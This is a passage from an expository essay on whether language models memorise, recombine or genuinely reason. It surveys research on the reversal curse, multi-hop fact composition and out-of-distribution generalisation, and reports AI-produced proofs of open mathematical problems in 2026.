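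In Claude, a French word and its English equivalent activate shared internal features. This is an important difference from Eiji Okada, because nothing in the sounds of his French lines connected them with the Japanese words he would have used to say the same thing. The link in Claude goes beyond sound, but it does not satisfy Emily Bender's demand for a connection with the world outside language.

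The researchers chose these examples. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only a small part of what the model was doing. They present the results as evidence that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

### Separating memory from reasoning

If a model both recites and reasons, it might be possible to remove one ability and leave the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

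The researchers divided the weights in some of the model's layers into many components. For each component, they estimated how much a small change would affect the model's predictions, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. A component that helps with many kinds of text has a large average effect, while one that matters only for reciting a particular passage has a large effect on that passage but almost none on average. They removed the components with the smallest average effects and tested the model again.

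| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering factual questions with a source to consult | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorised, but it was as good at logic as before. If its logical reasoning had depended on reciting memorised text, it should have got worse at both. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

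Arithmetic is closer to memory than one might expect. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still set out the solution but had lost some of its ability to calculate. Merullo and colleagues suggest that either the model had memorised the sums or calculation depends on narrow, specialised parts of the weights. The second explanation would fit Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics.

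The model's recall of facts also varied. It still did well on common kinds of fact, such as the largest city in a country, but its score for naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. Facts that appear often in the training data may be stored more robustly or in more places.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the same distinction by examining the training data. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced particular answers from two models made by the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used a mathematical approximation because retraining the models without each document would have taken far too much computation.

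Half of the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others were simple mathematics problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The researchers looked for the answer to each question in the 500 documents that most influenced the model's response. For factual questions, they found it 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

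The answers were not simply missing from the data. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents elsewhere in the collection that contained steps of the solution, but these had not had much influence. The influential documents tended to show how to do that kind of problem. For slopes, they included computer code and textbook questions that used the formula

$$\text{slope}=\frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1}.$$

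A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Documents that influenced the answer to one factual question mostly did not influence the answers to others. The models seem to have learned a method for finding slopes from many examples of people using it, much as an actor might pick up French grammar from many scripts.

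The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues admit that a few rare documents outside it might have supplied the answers. They think this is unlikely for such simple sums, and if it were true, the influence of the slope formula would be a strange coincidence. A more important limit is that the influence was shared only among questions of the same type, so the results do not show that the models had learned to reason in general.

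If methods are partly separate from facts, developers might be able to teach them separately. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models learn better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract, structured data with no meaning. This supports Ruis and colleagues only indirectly, but it suggests that some of what models learn from a text is not about its subject.

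### Orbits without gravity

The strongest evidence that a network can imitate a process without learning it comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. The force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and on the distance between them:

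$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would learn Newton's law of gravitation from planetary orbits. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions extremely well, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law would need only a few examples for this, but the transformer did badly.

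The researchers also searched for the formula that best described its predictions of force. They got a different one for each group of solar systems, and none of them made sense. One was

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

in which distance makes no difference at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

Something similar happened with Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move at least about 90 per cent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, though the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, which was all its training required.

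This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's general point, though it concerns skill rather than motives. Kepler predicted orbits without a theory of gravity, so a network that predicts orbits need not have learned about gravity either. Modular addition was different because no shortcut gave the right answer for thousands of unseen pairs. What a network learns from imitating a process therefore depends partly on whether an easier method gives the same results.

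What a model learns also depends on how researchers set up the task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three features of Vafa and colleagues' design. One was that the transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it only partly succeeded. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal map of space, and without a good map it could not calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

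Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary numbers instead of symbols, and added small errors to the training data so that it would learn to handle its own mistakes. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the planet's most recent positions, representations of Newton's force appeared inside it.

Their problem was easier than the original one, with a single planet, a fixed sun and gravity of constant strength. They also limited the network to the last few positions. This was a hint, since in Newton's physics the next position depends only on the recent past, but they did not give the network the law itself. A network given a whole orbit can predict the next position by continuing the curve. With only the last few positions, it has to compute how the planet is being pulled.

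## What counts as outside the training data, and what controlled training shows

In the orbit experiments, the researchers generated all the training data, so they knew what was new to the network. Outsiders can rarely tell what is new to Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose training data is vast and mostly secret. Yet when one of these models fails, people often say the task was outside its training distribution.

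### Explaining a failure after it happens

Jeremy Howard concludes that a conversation has left the training data when the model suddenly becomes stupid. One reader discussing his interview objects that anybody can say this after a failure, and that it explains nothing unless it also predicts failures. Howard also accepts that models can combine old material in new ways, which makes prediction harder. If the training distribution includes everything people have written and every possible recombination of it, it is hard to think of a task outside it.

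The phrase "outside the training distribution" is vague, but it may still identify a real weakness in language models. Sailors knew that scurvy struck on long voyages before anyone had heard of vitamin C, and captains could use that knowledge to predict when it was likely. The phrase would be as useful only if people applied it before the model answered.

The same two readers disagreed about whether learning a new board game counts, and had no agreed measure of how strange a game is. One thought it did count. The other thought most new games are made of familiar parts, and expected Claude to cope with a mix of chess, go and draughts. This reader thought a better example was *Baba Is You*, a video game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around.

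### Why nearly every new case is an extrapolation

Geometry gives an exact definition of "outside the training data". If each training example has two measurements, it can be plotted as a pin on a board, with a rubber band stretched around all the pins. Predicting for a point inside the band is interpolation, and predicting for a point outside it is extrapolation. With any number of measurements, the region that corresponds to the inside of the band is called the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every point.

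Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use this definition to show that new cases almost never fall inside the hull when there are many measurements. The reason is that a region with many dimensions is nearly all edge, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out. Draw a border inside a square, 5 per cent of its width on each side. The part inside the border covers 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the area. In a "cube" with 100 dimensions, the same part takes up only

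$$0.9^{100}\approx 0.00003$$

of the volume, so 99.997 per cent of the cube is border. A new point is almost certain to be near the edge in some respect, and there may be no training point beyond it.

For points scattered evenly through a ball with a large number of dimensions d, the number of training points needed to enclose a new one is about

$$N\approx\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

With 100 dimensions, that is 11 trillion points. Even a small language model may use 768 numbers to represent each token, which would require more than 10<sup>112</sup> points.

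Balestriero and colleagues found the same thing with real pictures. They used an image-recognition network to turn each picture into 512 numbers, then looked at only a few of those numbers. The table shows how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

| Pictures | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
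| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 numbers, practically every test picture would be an extrapolation. Programs still recognise such pictures very well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will fail.

A clock face with a pin on the rim at each hour and a band stretched around the pins shows why. The band runs straight from one pin to the next, so the point on the rim halfway between 12 and 1 is outside it. Finding that point is extrapolation by this definition, though anyone who has seen the twelve pins could place it.

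Howard's picture of a curve that goes wild where the data ends therefore needs a different measure of distance. If the data ended at its convex hull, his picture would wrongly predict that models fail at nearly everything. Anyone who says that a task is far from the training data has to say how they are measuring distance.

### New content, new combinations, greater length and changed rules

Suppose a model learns to give directions in a city from a million example journeys. Someone could then test it in four ways:

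| What is new | Test |
|---|---|
| Content | A journey to a street that opened last week |
| Combination | A journey from the library to the harbour, when the examples include both places but never that journey |
| Length | A journey with thirty turns, when no example had more than ten |
| Rules | Any journey after the city has reversed its one-way streets |

Without a map, the model cannot work out where the new street is, so failing that test is not evidence about its ability to generalise. It could pass the other three tests with what it has learned, if it is told about the one-way streets. A model might also do well on one test and badly on another. Researchers train small networks on made-up data to find out which changes cause errors.

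### Combining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested a model on new combinations of familiar facts. For example, a model that learns in separate sentences that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. The model had to answer directly, without writing "Michelle" first.

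The researchers invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each, 40,000 in all. They trained the network on every fact individually and on about 270,000 two-step combinations of facts, but they kept 5 per cent of the facts out of the combinations.

After 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99 per cent of its training examples right but at most 9.2 per cent of unseen combinations of the other facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of those combinations right too, the same delayed generalisation that other researchers had seen with modular addition. But even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to combine the facts in the 5 per cent.

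Wang and colleagues then tried a different kind of two-step inference, in which the network had to compare two entities, for instance to determine which was older. This time it also succeeded with facts that had appeared only individually in its training data.

The paper explains the difference by where the network stores its facts. A transformer processes its input through layers in a fixed order and cannot return to an earlier one. To find the birth year of Barack's wife, the network first looks up his wife in the earlier layers. By then it has passed the place where it first stored Michelle's birth year, so it needs a second copy in the later layers. Training had put copies there only for facts that served as the second step in some training example. To compare two people's ages, the network can look up both in the earlier layers at the same time, so it doesn't need second copies.

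The network had therefore learned the rule for combining facts, but could apply it only to facts stored in the right place. This result fits none of the three views well. The network answered combinations it had never seen, so it was not reciting, but a person who had learned the same rule would apply it to any fact they could remember.

Two studies from 2026 confirm the explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two steps separately. Their network could combine the facts when only the first was one it had never used in a combination, but failed when the second was, as the two-floor account predicts. When they made the upper and lower layers share weights, so that every fact was available on both floors, the network generalised in all cases.

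Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ran a four-layer network twice over each question, so that the second pass could use the early layers again. It learned to combine the facts that Wang and colleagues' network could not, while an ordinary eight-layer network, which does the same amount of computation, scored zero. With more repetitions, such networks could also follow longer chains of facts than any in their training data, although too many repetitions made the answers worse. The improvement may have limits, since *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a network with shared layers did not transfer its method to new facts as well as expected.

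A model that writes out its steps can get much the same benefit without a new design. Once it has written "Michelle", the name is part of its input, and it can look up her birth year starting from the bottom layer. The limit Wang and colleagues found therefore matters most when a model answers without writing out its reasoning.

### The reversal curse

Models can also fail to recall a fact when the question reverses it. In Berglund, Tong and colleagues' *The Reversal Curse* (2023), GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Given the names of 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79 per cent of the time. Given those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time.

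Web pages mention Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, so this could have reflected the training data. To control for that, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when asked questions such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but was right only 0.1 per cent of the time when asked the reverse, such as who Uriah Hawthorne was.

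The researchers also trained models on facts in which the name came first, then prompted them with the description. The models assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. In the 2023 talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans, one of the researchers, said there were "no signs of life at all" from the smallest model they tried to the largest, which had 175 billion parameters.

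GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in its prompt, so it could infer "B is A" from "A is B". Its failure to reverse facts from its training data came from how training stores them. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), training a model from left to right on "A is B" gives it practice at producing B after A, but none at producing A after B. Similarly, an actor who always comes in on cue may have to think hard to recall the cue if given only his line.

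Changing the training helped. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

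Ordinary training still produces the failure. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a network on 20,000 invented facts, showing it 19,800 in both directions and the other 200 in only one. The network got almost none of those 200 right in the reverse direction. This is strong evidence against the idea that a network will pick up any simple rule if it sees enough examples.

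When Coda-Forno and colleagues hid words in the training text and made the network fill them in, it got nearly all of the 200 right. But inside the network, a fact and its reverse looked no more related than two separate facts. The researchers suspect that the network had stored each fact twice instead of learning to reverse it, though their method could have missed a more complicated link.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a less demanding remedy. They added training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with a billion parameters then answered 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. Training from left to right therefore does not make the failure unavoidable, even if ordinary text does little to prevent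 it.

### Written reasoning on letter puzzles

Since writing out the steps helps with two-step questions, it might also help models with unfamiliar tasks in general. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. To apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

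There are four ways to apply two operations in a row: F1 then F2, F2 then F1, F1 twice and F2 twice. The researchers trained small networks on some of these sequences and tested them on others. Networks got every new string right when they had trained on the sequence of operations. After training on the three sequences other than F1 twice, a network solved 0.01 per cent of the problems that required F1 twice. It got the first step right and then typically finished as if the second operation had been F2. For example, it would turn APPL into CCYN, when the right answer is APPL.

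Another network was trained only on F1 followed by F2, then tested on F2 followed by F1. All of its answers were correct, but all of its intermediate steps were wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the network could write out the sequence it knew and still reach the correct answer. When the researchers used operations whose order does matter, it got nothing right. Someone who looked only at the answers in the first case would have thought the network had generalised.

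Networks did just as badly on string lengths missing from their training data. Those trained on four-letter strings got none of the strings of two, three, five or six letters completely right, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Training on text of varied lengths helped.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a general measure of distance, Δ, which compares the probabilities of cases in the training and test distributions. They prove that

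$$R_{\text{test}}\le R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta,$$

where R is the average error and B is the largest possible error. Unfortunately, Δ has its maximum value of 1 whenever the test cases could not have appeared in training. It is the same for a network that moves from four letters to five as for one that moves from four letters to Chinese poetry. The formula then only guarantees that the error is no more than the training error plus 2B, which is no help because the error can never be more than B. Their separate score for tasks, which counts new letters, new operations and new sequences of operations, is closer to what a tester needs.

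The networks learned a new sequence quickly when about 15 in every 100,000 examples were of that sequence. These were too few to supply most of the answers, so the result counts against the recitation view. But the networks did need examples of that particular sequence, as the improvisation view would predict.

### Whether small models can stand for large ones

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, raises three objections to this study. The network he read about had roughly 600,000 parameters, which he thinks is far too small to reason. He considers applying F1 and then F2 mere computation, because the network never has to choose between approaches or backtrack after a mistake. He also objects that the researchers tested no people, though they criticise models for faults that people share, such as relying on templates and struggling outside their own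 field.

In a revised version of the study, Zhao and colleagues answer the first objection fairly well. They trained networks with up to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. They also trained two existing language models further on the puzzles. On a new sequence of familiar operations, Llama 3 8B got 8.52 per cent right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01 per cent. After training on puzzles with exactly two operations, both models scored close to zero on puzzles with one or three operations.

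Even so, these models had to infer what F1 and F2 meant from a narrow set of examples, without an explanation in ordinary language. Nothing in the examples suggested that the number of operations could vary. By contrast, OpenAI's o1-preview could decode messages with uncommon alphabet shifts when researchers explained the shift to it. The letter puzzles are therefore better evidence about what models learn from narrow training than about what a broadly trained model can do with clear instructions.

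The variety of the training data may matter more than the size of the model. Zhao and colleagues trained their network on only three sequences of operations, and it failed on the fourth. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on hundreds of thousands of combinations built from 200 kinds of relation, and it learned to handle new combinations of facts that had already been combined with others in training. It learned faster when the training data contained more combinations for each fact, but adding more data with the same mixture made no difference. A larger network learned in fewer steps but still could not combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training.

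Small networks can also outperform large models. In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues' network had to work out how two entities compared from a long list of facts about others, and scored 99.3 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the relevant facts in their prompts, scored at best 37.3 per cent, against 33.3 per cent for guessing. The small network had the advantage of training on those facts for a very long time, but the result shows that a large model's failure at a task does not mean that transformers cannot learn it.

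Results from small models are most likely to apply to large ones when they depend on features both share. Most large models also pass each token through their layers in a fixed order and learn by predicting text from left to right. As expected, the reversal curse appeared in GPT-3 at every size, and GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry in its knowledge of real families. A failure that comes from seeing only four-letter strings is less likely to carry over, because a large model has been trained on text of almost every length.

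## Results on unsolved problems and on puzzles designed to be new

Unsolved problems are a strong test of the recitation view because outsiders can be fairly sure that a model's training data does not contain the answers, even when that data is secret. If Eiji Okada had answered, in French, a question that no French speaker had ever managed to answer, nobody would think he had learned the reply from a tape.

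Unsolved problems are a weaker test of the improvisation view. A model may have seen every step of a solution in separate papers and only had to combine them. Jeremy Howard described models' early solutions to Erdős problems this way. AI systems solved much harder problems later in 2026, and each solution raises the question of whether the method was new as well as the answer.

### New answers from earlier methods

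In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square until one diagonal is also one unit long gives five. He conjectured that the number of pairs cannot grow much faster than the number of points.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and innovative because it used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. These ideas concern number fields, which are systems of numbers such as all those of the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. Mathematicians had already thought of using number fields on this problem, but the approach was hard to carry out, and most experts seem to have believed the conjecture. Within weeks,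 people had substantially improved on the model's result. Howard could accept all of this and still describe the proof as recombination.

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are a clearer case of a new answer reached with an earlier method. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down in a finite time, and in September an OpenAI system proved that it can. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) gives much of the credit to Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and his former student Luis Martínez Zoroa. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) carries the headline "The method is ours", and OpenAI corrected its announcement to acknowledge the Spanish researchers' contribution. The system still went well beyond recitation, because it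 finished a proof that the method's inventors had not finished.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of a new method. The conjecture concerns problems like setting a room full of clocks to match a list of statements such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". If all the statements can be true together, this is easy, because you can set one clock and work out the others one comparison at a time. But if a few statements are wrong, each one throws off every clock that depends on it.

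Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. Suppose the best possible setting makes 99 per cent of the statements true. The conjecture implies that, if the dials have enough hours, finding a setting that makes even 1 per cent of them true is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, along with results on hundreds of other problems. The release included a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

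A code in this sense is a way of writing out an answer at great length, so that someone who checks only a few places can usually tell whether the writer is cheating. A noise test makes small random changes to the answer and checks whether it survives them. The changes must be gentle enough that an honest writer almost always passes, but disruptive enough to expose a cheat.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) explains how the new code manages both. The code hides each possible answer inside a much larger set of symbols and uses a complicated rule to read it back. The random changes rarely affect what an honest writer's rule reads, but they eliminate most of the more elaborate ways of cheating. An existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra deals with the simpler ones. Other researchers proposed a more complicated test for the same purpose in 2018, but could not fit it into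 a complete proof.

Much of the proof is borrowed, but its central device appears to be new. Xie found no earlier version of the device, though that judgement relies on AI readings of the proof and searches of the literature. Moshkovitz knows the field far better, but she sent her messages on the day of the release, when almost nobody had understood the proof. She also complained that the proof was impossible to read without AI help, and that it used earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not rule this out.

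According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, and his team rushed to publish a related result. The Chinese site Huxiu reports in *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026) that this result was weaker than OpenAI's but, like OpenAI's, depended on a new code. If the human team's code counts as an invention, it seems the model's should too.

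### The invariant subspace problem

One transformation of a flat surface doubles every horizontal distance and halves every vertical one. It moves almost every line through the centre, but the horizontal line stays where it is, because its points only slide along it. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that if the coordinates are complex numbers, every transformation of this general kind in a finite number of dimensions keeps at least one line in place.

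In infinitely many dimensions, a point is an endless list of numbers. One transformation moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero at the front:

$$(a_1,a_2,a_3,\dots)\mapsto(0,a_1,a_2,\dots)$$

This transformation keeps no line in place, but it does have a larger invariant subspace, the set of all lists that begin with zero. A list in that set still begins with zero after the transformation. The invariant subspace problem is whether every transformation has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point at its centre. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have both lengths and angles, and transformations that stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor.

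On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal Claude model. The counterexample is a transformation of a space. Applying it repeatedly to any point other than the centre, and combining the results, gets arbitrarily close to every other point in the space. Therefore no smaller part of the space, other than the centre alone, contains all the results of applying the transformation to its own points. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes the construction as a stack of small shifting blocks. The group rebuilt the formal proof, and three separate proof checkers accepted it.

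Mathematicians had looked for counterexamples before. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built transformations without invariant subspaces in Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. One of OpenAI's October results was a closely related example, a transformation without a *hyperinvariant* subspace. This is an invariant subspace that also stays in place under every transformation that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the original. Such subspaces are rarer, so it is easier to build a transformation that has none. Xie reports that OpenAI's construction also joins shifts together. These similarities make it plausible that Claude adapted known ideas, but they do not show how much of the block construction was its own.

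In 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming that every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has a non-trivial closed invariant subspace. A model trained on the mathematical literature had probably seen this wrong answer twice and had never seen the right one, so the papers do not support the recitation view. The case is similar to that of a model trained mostly on base 10 arithmetic that has to add in base 9.

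### How far recombination can explain the proofs

Xie looked at 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October release and often found an established theorem applied in an unfamiliar setting. For example, one proof uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to settle a famous question about a group of symmetries. Some proofs also resemble earlier work that they do not cite. In one case, a related paper appears six times in the summary of the model's reasoning but not in the finished proof.

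But Xie also classified several proof devices as new, and reused one of them, a lemma from a proof about simple electronic circuits, to prove a further theorem about a wider class of circuits. Reuse is a practical way to tell a new method from a new answer, since a method can solve other problems. Xie found no new theory on the scale of those that have reorganised whole fields of mathematics.

The timing of some proofs suggests that their ingredients were already well known, since several groups then tend to find a solution at almost the same time. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture, which compares two ways of combining a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants remain manageable for large grids, and the conjecture says that permanents do not. In *I've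 been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports that the companies proved different lower bounds on the number of steps a permanent needs, which for some constant c are

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}\quad\text{(Anthropic)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{c(\log n)^{5/4}}\quad\text{(OpenAI)}.$$

The difference suggests that neither company simply copied the other's proof.

Something similar happened with the exponential time hypothesis, according to the references in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026). The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which the solver must set n switches on or off to make a list of conditions true. If it holds, the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's refutation is dated 17 October and Claude's 26 October, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary one in November. These may not have been independent discoveries,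 because news that a hypothesis has been refuted is a big hint to everyone else.

A simpler proof also followed an AI system's proof of the Komlós conjecture. The conjecture is that, in any collection of arrows no longer than one unit each, some can be reversed so that the total stays within a fixed limit in every coordinate. The limit is the same however many arrows and dimensions there are. According to *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026), the first proof used advanced existing mathematics, much of which turned out to be unnecessary. Using powerful existing tools fits the improvisation view, but human mathematicians' first proofs are often clumsy too.

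In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson criticises people who keep changing what would impress them. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have treated an AI solution to a Millennium Problem as a reason to panic. He now sees a "neverending shell game", in which people say that nobody ever doubted AI could do the latest thing and that they will pay attention when it does the next one.

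This criticism applies to anyone who said that models could never prove important theorems. It applies less to Howard, who accepted that nobody knew how far recombination could go. But his view needs a limit that somebody could check. The code in the Unique Games proof is the best candidate so far for something beyond recombination. If someone replies that the code must have been made of familiar pieces, but doesn't say what an unfamiliar piece would look like, they are no longer making a prediction.

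### Unpublished problems in physics

Most research consists of smaller steps than solving a famous problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations from physicists, all with answers that were unpublished and hard to guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for each. The study tested five AI agents on them, with and without web search.

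| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

At first Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When the physicists checked, they found that Astra's answers were correct and their own solutions contained mistakes. Astra therefore cannot have been repeating the physicists' answers to those problems.

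The agents still relied heavily on memory. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, yet most agents did almost as well without the web, so they must have memorised large parts of the literature. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends an earlier result with known techniques. The results are therefore strong evidence that models can adapt what they have learned, but they show little about whether models can develop new methods.

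In one problem, the agents had to adapt a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, when Opus could search the web, it took its starting values from a related paper instead of from the question. Both errors are like answering a base-9 sum in base 10, and the improvisation view predicts them. Astra avoided them, so the weakness varies widely between models of the same year.

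Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, and Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked that way. They also graded only the final numbers. *PHYRD* (2026) tests the derivations, and 43 of its 106 problems change the theoretical conditions of published research. The failures it found include missing arguments and algebra mistakes.

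### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, are meant to require almost no background knowledge, whereas physics problems require years of it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to another grid. For instance, every blue shape might fall until it lands on a red line, and then turn red. The designers try to give each puzzle its own rule and keep some puzzles private, so a model cannot have stored the answers.

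A model can still be trained on puzzles similar to those in the test. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on a restricted set of ARC puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. OpenAI had included published ARC puzzles in o3's training data, which was allowed. The test puzzles followed rules that were new to o3 in a format it had been trained on, and the score alone cannot show how much that training helped.

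The software around a model can also raise its score. Earlier in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got GPT-4o to solve about half the puzzles in a public set by having it write around 8,000 short programs for each one. His software selected among the programs by checking which reproduced the examples, so GPT-4o had to come up with the right rule but did not have to recognise it. Later versions of ARC-AGI are harder, and the third uses small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by acting. The 2024 scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026.

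### Many attempts and a reliable check

The same division of labour helps in mathematics. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000, and a program rejects every wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is

$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 0.993.$$

The whole system then succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time, even though the model fails on 99.9 per cent of its attempts. A model that improvises, and usually gets unfamiliar problems wrong, could still prove new theorems this way.

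*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes a system of this kind. Turturean chose the problem, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and wrote software to coordinate many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. Some copies searched for existing ideas or proposed new ones, others combined and tested them, and some supervised the rest. Lean then checked the proof. The repeated attempts make it hard to infer how reliable the model is by itself, though they cannot fully explain the result, since random guessing would never produce a long proof.

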